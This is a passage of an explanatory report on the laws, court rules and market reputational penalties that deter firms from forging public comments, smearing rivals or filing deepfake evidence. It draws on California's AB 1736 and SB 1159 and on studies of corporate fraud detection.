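The main federal law makes it a crime to knowingly make a materially false statement to a federal agency, punishable by up to five years in prison. It should cover a consultant who files comments on a rule in the names of people who never wrote them. But it applies to statements made to Congress mostly in administrative matters and official investigations, so it probably didn't cover the half million fake letters that the broadband industry's contractors sent to Congress. It also exempts what the parties to a lawsuit tell the judge, which perjury law and the court's own penalties cover.

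Only federal prosecutors can bring these charges. There is no widely known prosecution for a fake comment on a proposed rule. The contractors behind the fake net neutrality comments paid penalties under state law.

State law gives more options to a person whose name a company has used. In California it is a crime to impersonate a real person online without consent in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud somebody, and the victim can sue. But a contractor who signs a resident's name to a letter about gas heaters may not be trying to harm or defraud anyone in the legal sense, even though the letter deceives an official. California's privacy law restricts what larger businesses can do with personal data, but individuals can sue under it only over certain data breaches, so a resident who learns that a marketing database supplied their name for a forged letter has to complain to the state.

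The table shows who could act against the bicycle maker, depending on whom it deceived.

| The lie | Could the rival bring an antitrust claim? | Who else could act |
|---|---|---|
| Forged letters to Congress about a bill | Almost certainly not | State prosecutors, and perhaps the people named |
| Forged comments on a federal rule | Probably not | Federal or state prosecutors |
| Fake test results in the rival's permit case | Possibly, because the law is unsettled | Federal prosecutors, if the agency is federal |
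| Fake test results sent to a private standards body | Probably, if the standard itself cost it sales | Depends on the body's rules |
| A fake video filed in a lawsuit | Possibly | The judge, and prosecutors |

### California's new ban on faked support

Since the 1970s, California's Political Reform Act has prohibited lobbyists from sending state officials messages in the name of an invented person, or of a real person who has not consented. The state later extended the ban to lobbying firms but not to their clients. A company's marketing department could therefore forge such messages without violating the ban, provided that no lobbyist took part.

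AB 1736, which the governor signed on 13 July 2026, closes that gap. It covers anyone who employs a lobbyist or hires a lobbying firm, whether or not they use AI. A violation is a misdemeanour, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1736* (2026), which reproduces the text. The new sentence refers to a "lobbying employer", apparently by mistake, since the act defines a "lobbyist employer". A court would probably treat the two terms as the same, but a defence lawyer might argue that they differ.

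A client that asks its contractors no questions might still be fined under the Californian act, if the state can show that it caused messages to be sent in real people's names without their consent. The act prohibits employers from causing such messages to be sent, and the prohibition does not mention knowledge. A criminal conviction requires a knowing or wilful violation, but an administrative fine does not. In New York, by contrast, the attorney general did not find that the broadband companies had broken the law in 2017, partly because there was no evidence that they knew directly of the fraud.

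The state has rarely enforced the ban. According to the Assembly Committee on Elections' *AB 1736* (2026), the commission responsible has brought one case under the rules on deceptive lobbying. In 2012 it fined a lobbying firm and a lobbyist $2,000 over a message sent to the legislature on behalf of a coalition that didn't exist. One fine of that size in about 50 years would not worry a company with a million dollars at stake. The commission sponsored AB 1736, which suggests it may now be more interested in such cases.

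### Who counts as a member of the public?

SB 1159, signed on 30 September, amends seven Californian laws that let people request government records, speak at public meetings and comment on rules or building projects. In each law, terms such as "person" and "member of the public" no longer include AI systems, autonomous agents or robots. GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) reproduces the full text.

The bill's author, Senator Christopher Cabaldon, worried that small towns would have two days to find three or four comments from residents among tens of thousands of automated ones. The first version would have done very little about forgery. At a March hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2026), Senator Roger Niello asked how it would have prevented the fake emails to the air districts. Cabaldon answered that "there's nothing to enforce in the bill", because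 it only relieved agencies of the duty to treat a bot as a human. The Assembly's privacy committee later pointed out that no agency treated AI as a person.

In June the committee added two provisions to make the bill more useful. One lets people use AI, including assistive technology for disabilities, to help them take part, as long as the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". A shop worker who has a chatbot write one letter is clearly covered. Someone whose AI agent files 300 objections in an afternoon probably isn't, but the provision sets no numerical limit.

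The actual ban is in the other provision, which prohibits anyone from knowingly using AI to falsely represent that a human being appeared before a government agency, submitted information to it or otherwise engaged with it. This covers submissions in the names of invented residents and of real residents who never wrote. But the law doesn't set a penalty or specify who enforces it. Prosecutors could probably use California's unfair competition law, which lets them seek up to $2,500 for each unlawful act by a business. The maximum would be $50 million for 20,000 proven forgeries, but only $7,500 for three.

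Both laws passed without a single vote against them on the floor of either house, and both should take effect on 1 January 2027.

### Would the laws catch the gas-heater emails?

Neither law applies to messages sent in 2025. If someone repeated the Southern California campaign next year, using the same contractors and keeping the client's name secret, each law would cover only part of it.

| Feature of the campaign | AB 1736 | SB 1159 |
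|---|---|---|
| The target is a regional air board | Not covered | Covered |
| The consultant is not a registered lobbyist | Not covered, unless the consultant employs or hires one | Covered, if the consultant knowingly used AI |
| The funder stays anonymous | Covered only if the funder employs or hires lobbyists | Covered only if the funder knowingly used AI |
| The forged emails came from a template, without AI | Covered | Not covered |

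The Political Reform Act regulates the lobbying of state officials, not local agencies, and a regional air district almost certainly counts as local. AB 1736 would therefore not cover the emails even if a registered lobbyist had forged all 20,000 of them. SB 1159 covers every government agency, but the state would have to prove that AI produced the false impression. The emails that prompted SB 1159 might not have violated it, since CiviClick denies that the campaign used any AI and the air district could not establish that it did.

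Legislators could solve most of this by combining the two laws. AB 1736 prohibits forged support however it is made, and SB 1159 protects local agencies. A combined ban would have covered the three people who denied writing to the Southern California board, the ten forged letters in the Bay Area, and any similar campaign run by software or by hand. But neither law requires anyone to disclose who paid for a campaign, so an anonymous funder would not have broken either one if every sender had consented.

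An older Californian law doesn't cover attempts to influence an air board's vote either. Since 2019 the state has prohibited people from using bots to mislead others about whether they are human, but only when the aim is to sell something or influence an election.

### "You're not human, you're an AI"

Two civil liberties groups opposed SB 1159. Oakland Privacy pointed out that advocates legitimately send officials thousands of similar emails, and that the bill gave officials no clear way to tell which were human. Officials might have to investigate the senders to find out, and that would undermine the Brown Act, California's law on local public meetings, which lets people comment under an alias or without giving a name or address. The group also feared that officials would dismiss unwelcome criticism by saying "you're not human, you're an AI", according to the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies,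 and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1159* (2026).

The First Amendment Coalition was more concerned about public records. A reporter may use AI to send the same request to many agencies, for example to find out how many police forces use a certain camera. The coalition feared an agency could call the requester an AI and refuse to answer. Both groups said agencies could already reject requests that were too broad or burdensome.

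The June changes addressed part of this. The final law protects a reporter who uses AI to write a request, and it measures volume by the person's engagement with "a governmental agency". This wording suggests that one request to each of 58 counties would count as one request per county, not as 58. But an agency still makes the first decision about who is human, and the law provides no appeal for a person the agency wrongly ignores, who might have to sue.

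Cabaldon raised this problem at the hearing, asking what would happen to the 1% if agencies made the right decision 99% of the time. If an agency received 20,000 comments from bots and 2,000 from real people, a filter that was 99% accurate on both would discard 20 real comments and accept 200 from bots. Those errors might be tolerable in a count of opinions, but they would be serious for the 20 people whose comments were discarded.

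No such filter exists for letters. SB 1159 lets agencies use the free detection tools that AI companies must provide under the state's labelling law. These tools could expose a carelessly made deepfake at an online meeting, but they don't work on emails.

### Checking who commented

Federal law doesn't require agencies to verify who comments on a proposed rule. Regulations.gov, the website that most federal agencies use, accepts anonymous comments and uses a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated submissions. In 2021, a federal advisory body on administrative procedure recommended that agencies consider such tools and let people request the removal of comments falsely filed in their names. People can request removal only if they find the comment, so this works best where agencies publish names in a searchable form, whereas the ten Bay Area forgeries went to board members privately.

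State practice is still at an early stage. According to the Senate privacy committee's analysis, some agencies are exploring identity checks, CAPTCHAs, or flags for submissions that arrive in improbable patterns. Cabaldon also mentioned, without endorsing it, a biometric system that confirms somebody is human without identifying them. That system would answer part of Oakland Privacy's objection, but it would not have helped with the merger letters, because a real person used the site. It would also exclude people who won't have their face or eyes scanned to make a minor complaint.

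A CAPTCHA has a similar gap. It can slow down a program that submits a million comments, but a contractor can pay people to pass it, and submitting fifty well-argued letters from invented residents would require passing it only fifty times. How strictly an agency checks commenters should depend on what it wants to learn. It can judge arguments without knowing who made them, but if it intends to cite public opposition as a reason for its decision, it should first confirm that a sample of the opponents exist.

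### Fake evidence in court

Courts have stronger defences because the other side sees the evidence and has a strong incentive to challenge it. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a housing dispute in Alameda County, California, the plaintiffs filed videos that supposedly showed witnesses speaking. In one, the witness's voice was monotonous and her face kept repeating the same movements. In September 2025 Judge Victoria Kolakowski concluded that the plaintiffs had submitted deepfakes and dismissed their case.

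People without a lawyer filed those videos against a company, so the case is not evidence that companies do the same. There is no widely known case of a company filing a deepfake as evidence. A company has more to lose, since the judge can end the case in its opponent's favour, its lawyers risk their licences, and its employees may have to testify about where the file came from.

A better fake might still be admitted as evidence. Under the federal rules of evidence, a party only has to offer enough support for a reasonable jury to find that a recording is genuine, and testimony from a witness who recognizes the voice can be enough. Judges and lawyers who advise on the rules have considered two changes. The first, proposed Rule 707, would apply the reliability standards for expert witnesses to AI output that a party presents without an expert. They published it for comment in August 2025,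 and under the usual timetable it could not take effect before December 2027. But it covers AI analysis that a party openly presents as such, not forged recordings.

The second, which they decided to keep in reserve, would deal with deepfakes. The party challenging a recording would first have to produce evidence that AI had fabricated it. The other side would then have to show that the recording was more likely genuine than not, a higher standard than the present one. The first step would prevent companies from calling every awkward recording a deepfake. For instance, Tesla's argument that Elon Musk's fame made him a likely target would not have been enough to make Walter Huang's family meet the higher standard.

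## Do firms that are caught lose business?

Samsung paid a small fine for its campaign in Taiwan, and Facebook paid none for its campaigns against Google and TikTok. But a firm can lose more than the fine when people learn what it did. Customers may go elsewhere, lenders may charge more and suppliers may want cash in advance. Economists call these losses the reputational penalty. They are part of L in the break-even formula, and after some kinds of misconduct they are several times larger than the fine.

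### Measuring a lost reputation

A company's share price depends on how much investors expect the company to earn, so the price usually falls when they learn of misconduct. Researchers subtract fines, compensation and other direct costs from the loss in market value and treat the remainder as the reputational penalty.

Suppose the electric bicycle maker is a listed company worth $100 million. A regulator announces that the maker faked the video of a rival's bicycle on fire, and its shares fall 7% while the whole market falls 1%. If the shares usually move in line with the market, the news cost the maker about 6% of its value, or $6 million. Investors expect it to pay $2 million in fines and damages. Another $1 million of its value came from extra sales due to the fake video, which will now stop. The remaining $3 million is the reputational penalty.

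The method relies on investors predicting future losses accurately, and it underestimates the damage if the news leaked earlier, because the share price will already have fallen. It also works only for companies with traded shares, so it can't measure what a café or a small Amazon seller loses, though cheap AI should tempt small firms first.

### Whom did the firm cheat?

In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Karpoff, Lee and Martin examined all 585 companies that US authorities pursued for false accounts between 1978 and 2002. Part of the fall in these companies' share prices corrected for the inflation caused by the false accounts, and part reflected expected legal penalties. The researchers attributed the rest to lost reputation. Companies that relied more on trust and less on written contracts lost more reputation.

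News of an American case often comes out in pieces over several years, which makes the fall in the company's share price hard to measure. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) avoids this problem by studying Britain, where financial regulators used to announce a case only once they had finished it and set the fine. Private lawsuits rarely followed. The study excluded cases with earlier leaks or other confusing news, which left 40 announcements from 2001 to early 2011. It compared the change in each company's share price over three days with the change predicted from the wider market. It also separated wrongs against customers or investors, such as selling people unsuitable financial products, from wrongs against outsiders, such as weak checks on money laundering.

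| Misconduct | Study | Average fall in the firm's value | Legal payments | Reputational penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False accounts, US | Karpoff and colleagues | 38% | 3.3% | 25.3% |
| Wrongs against customers or investors, UK | Armour and colleagues | 2.62% | 0.31% | 2.31% |
| Wrongs against outsiders, UK | Armour and colleagues | None | 0.19% | None |

In the first row, the missing 9.3% is the correction of the inflated price. The American figures are probably so much larger because false accounts mislead investors about the value of the whole company, while many of the British offences were minor and most of the companies were huge. Larger companies in the British sample lost a smaller share of their value.

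The British companies that wronged outsiders paid higher fines, relative to their size, than those that wronged customers or investors, yet investors did not mark down their shares. Studies of polluters have had similar results. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that polluters' shares fell by about as much as the legal penalties would cost them. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, reputation accounted for about a fifth of the fall, a share statistically indistinguishable from zero. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis, then extended it to newer data, and again found no significant reputational penalty.

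The usual explanation is that customers act out of self-interest. Customers who read that their bank sold other people bad investments worry about their own. A steel buyer gets the same steel whether or not the mill poisoned a river, and so has little reason to change supplier or ask for a lower price.

The size of the penalty for cheating customers is less certain than the contrast between the two groups. Armour and colleagues cite a study of a larger set of corporate lawsuits that found smaller reputational losses, perhaps because it included less serious cases.

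### Would customers punish a smear?

None of these studies tested smears or forged letters, so applying them means judging who the victims are. Forged letters to a regulator seem similar to pollution in this respect, because they wrong the people named, the officials and the public, while the firm's customers get the same product as before. If so, a firm that forges letters has little to fear beyond the legal penalty.

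The British evidence on outsiders is thin, however. Of the 14 cases, seven were failures to report transactions and four were breaches of money-laundering rules. Only two involved market misconduct, such as trading in shares to move their price. Investors who overlook reporting failures might react differently to a company that signs a dead man's name to a letter. An official who will decide on the firm's next permit is also not much of an outsider, and can harm it much as losing a customer would.

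A smear harms a rival, which is an outsider, but it also deceives customers. The 600 buyers who switched to the bicycle maker because of the fake fire are now its customers, and they might reasonably wonder whether it would also lie about its own batteries. So investors should expect a smear to cost a firm more than forged letters would, though probably less than lying to customers about its own product, because buyers who were misled about a rival may still like the bicycle they bought.

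The difference can change a firm's decision. The small firm in the earlier example would lose $10 million if exposed, so an AI smear paid only if the chance of exposure was below 5.8%. Suppose $9 million of that loss was reputational damage and $1 million was fines. If customers did not mind the lie, the firm would lose only the $1 million, and the smear would pay at any chance of exposure below 58%.

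In a VoxEU column, Armour and colleagues concluded that regulators should set much higher penalties for wrongs against outsiders, because the market adds no penalty of its own. Laws against deceiving officials mostly do the opposite. California's only fine under its old ban on faked support was $2,000, while false advertising against a competitor has cost firms millions.

All this evidence also predates generative AI, so it can't show whether people resent an AI-made fake more than a human-written one. If they do, the penalty could be larger than these studies suggest.

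### Ski resorts and the chairlift app

Fast exposure can discourage a lie even without a fine. Ski resorts publish their own figures for fresh snow, and skiers use them to decide where to go. *Wintertime for Deceptive Advertising?* (Zinman and Zitzewitz, 2016) compared the reports of 437 resorts in the United States and Canada with government data for the four seasons from 2004 to 2008. The resorts reported an average of 1.40 inches a day, while a government model estimated 1.22 inches and nearby weather stations recorded 1.08.

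That gap alone proves little, because people build ski resorts where it snows a lot. But the resorts also reported about 22% more snow at weekends than on weekdays, while the government data showed no significant difference. More skiers choose a resort according to the snow at weekends, so exaggeration should be most profitable then. Most resorts seem to have been roughly honest, while perhaps 10 to 15% added half an inch or more at weekends. Resorts that offered unhappy skiers their money back exaggerated less.

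On 8 January 2009 SkiReport.com, a website that collected the resorts' figures, added a feature to its iPhone app that let skiers post their own reports from the chairlift. The reports appeared directly below the official figure. One skier complained that Jackson Hole had received about 0 inches of snow that day, not 15. In an earlier version of the paper, Zinman and Zitzewitz (2012) found that after the change, weekend exaggeration at resorts with good iPhone reception fell by 0.22 to 0.27 inches relative to other resorts, which more or less eliminated it.

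The published version reduces this result to a postscript and calls it "merely suggestive". Resorts with good reception may differ in other ways, and webcams on the slopes were spreading at about the same time. The earlier version also found that visits to resorts' websites rose with reported snow on weekdays but not at weekends, so skiers apparently already distrusted the weekend figures. If the lies earned resorts little, a small risk of embarrassment from the app would be enough to stop them.

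A resort publishes its snow report under its own name, so anyone who disproves the report knows who lied, but disproving a fake complaint about a bicycle doesn't reveal who wrote it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an app raises the chance that people spot a lie from 10% to 80%. The resort's chance of exposure rises by the same amount. If investigators can trace only one in fifty of the anonymous smears that people spot to the firm that commissioned it, that firm's chance of exposure rises from 0.2% to 1.6%. Quick checking would protect the rival mainly by making the smear less likely to work.

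### Why Bell Pottinger collapsed

The public relations firm Bell Pottinger lost its whole business over one campaign. Oakbay Capital, a company controlled by South Africa's Gupta family, paid it £100,000 a month, according to The Global Legal Post's *Bell Pottinger goes into administration*. The Guptas were accused of profiting from their closeness to President Jacob Zuma, and the campaign diverted attention from this by portraying Zuma's opponents as agents of "white monopoly capital". Bell Pottinger first said it was the victim of a smear, then admitted to an "inappropriate and offensive" social media campaign, according to TobaccoTactics' *Bell Pottinger*.

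South Africa's opposition Democratic Alliance complained to the Public Relations and Communications Association, a trade body in London, according to The Conversation's *How PR giant Bell Pottinger made itself look bad*. The association concluded that the campaign was "likely to inflame racial discord in South Africa", DW reported, and expelled the firm for five years on 4 September 2017. Bell Pottinger could have kept working after the expulsion, since almost anywhere in the world anyone can practise public relations, but losing its clients put it out of business. Three days after the expulsion, managers told staff that the firm was about to fail, according to City AM's *Personality clashes and the poisoned client*, and by 12 September administrators had taken over. HSBC and the construction company Carillion were among the clients that left, and BusinessLIVE's *Bell Pottinger’s British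 business collapses after South African scandal* (2017) reported that the firm had also lost its second-biggest shareholder and failed to find a buyer.

Bell Pottinger had survived two earlier exposures. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Bell Pottinger "incited racial hatred" in South Africa* (2017) recalls that in 2011 the firm told the Bureau's reporters it could use "dark arts" on the public. In 2016 the Bureau revealed that the Pentagon had secretly paid the firm $500 million for propaganda work in Iraq. In 2017, however, the firm's own trade body ruled against it, so clients no longer had to judge a newspaper's allegation for themselves. The harm was also racial, and few companies would want to defend a link to that.

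Research on reputation suggests why clients such as Samsung and Facebook survived their scandals more easily. Companies hire an agency to make them look good, and a notorious agency makes them look bad, so every client has a selfish reason to leave, even one that doesn't care about South Africa. People who buy a Samsung phone don't have to defend the purchase publicly. An agency also has little apart from its staff and client list, and its clients can switch to a competitor within weeks, whereas Samsung still had factories and phones that people wanted.

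One collapse doesn't prove that agencies always suffer more than their clients. Burson-Marsteller stayed in business after its emails for Facebook became public in 2011. KPMG, an accountancy firm whose business also depends on trust, was implicated in the same South African scandal and survived. Oakbay is a poor test of how clients fare, because the Guptas were already in trouble over their ties to Zuma.

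The head of the trade body said most of Bell Pottinger's employees bore no responsibility for the South African work, The Drum (2017) reported. Some of them still lost their jobs because of the penalty, which gives staff at other agencies a reason to object when a colleague accepts a client like Oakbay.

### How much does nobody find?

A reputational penalty deters a firm only if somebody exposes its misconduct. The best estimate of how often that happens comes from accounting. Arthur Andersen audited about a fifth of America's large listed companies until a scandal at one of its clients, the energy company Enron, destroyed the auditor. From late 2001 Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, and journalists and investors searched those companies for similar fraud.

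Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used this burst of attention to estimate how much fraud normally stays hidden. They looked only at frauds that began before the scandal, which the extra scrutiny could not have deterred, and assumed that Andersen's clients had cheated as often as other companies. For example, if investigators found fraud at 3% of former Andersen clients but only 1% of other companies (invented numbers), the other companies would have had at least two hidden frauds for each one found.

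The researchers estimate that about a third of corporate frauds are detected, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. The true share is likely to be lower, because the extra scrutiny probably missed some frauds too. The researchers also estimate that 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year. These are alleged frauds, since nearly all such cases end in settlements.

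Exposed covert campaigns, too, can be a small part of the total, even among large companies that outsiders watch closely, but the one-third figure probably doesn't apply to them. Auditors inspect a listed company's accounts every year, while nobody routinely audits its public relations contracts. However, a smear has to appear in public to work, and its victim knows at once that something is wrong. Victims may therefore notice more than a third of smears, but the share that anybody traces to a client is probably much lower. The 10% figure doesn't apply at all, because managers who inflate profits can gain from the share price in a way that managers who smear a rival usually can't.

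The estimate also helps show how much deterrence comes from reputation. Karpoff and colleagues calculated that for each dollar by which false accounts had inflated a company's value, exposure cost it that dollar plus another $3.08. Lost reputation made up $2.71 of the $3.08 and legal penalties 36 cents. If we count the inflated dollar as the company's gain when nobody finds out, a company with a one in three chance of exposure gains $1 two times out of three and loses $3.08 the third time, so it loses 36 cents on average. If it faced only the legal penalties, it would gain about 55 cents on average. A firm that deceives a regulator, and whose customers don't care, is closer to the second case.

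### Who exposes a campaign?

In an earlier study, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light, reading about 800 news items on each. No single group exposed most of them. Employees exposed 17%, the media and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices such fraud, 7%. Journalists mattered more in the biggest cases, and the media's share rose to 24% when the researchers weighted each case by the fines and settlements that followed.

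Financial rewards encouraged employees to report fraud. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who reveals fraud against the government can collect 15 to 30% of the money the government recovers. Such rewards are most likely in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14% in others. Successful claimants in the study collected an average of $46.7 million. The researchers found no sign that a 2002 law protecting whistleblowers had any effect. Of the employees who gave their names, 82% said that their employer had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties.

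An employee who reveals a smear would usually get no such reward, because smearing a rival takes no money from the government. The same is true of most forged letters. A victim can offer its own reward, as BYD did. This encourages insiders to come forward but may also lead others to invent evidence, so a sensible victim pays only for documents it can check, such as bank records.

Victims and leakers have played a larger part in exposing smears than the accounting study would suggest, as the British Airways, Namyang and Samsung cases showed. A competitor falsely accused of selling bicycles that catch fire knows the claim is false before any journalist does, and it has money for lawyers and a commercial reason to pursue the matter.

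Forged letters seldom have a victim with so much at stake, which helps explain why it was mostly reporters, agency staff and campaign groups who exposed them.

Platforms can see evidence that none of these people can, such as login records and the addresses behind a group of accounts. But those records often identify only the contractor, as in the Stoic case, and a platform may punish the victim, as Amazon did with Zac Plansky. If a platform deletes the fakes without telling anyone, it limits the damage to the rival, but the client loses only what it paid for the campaign.
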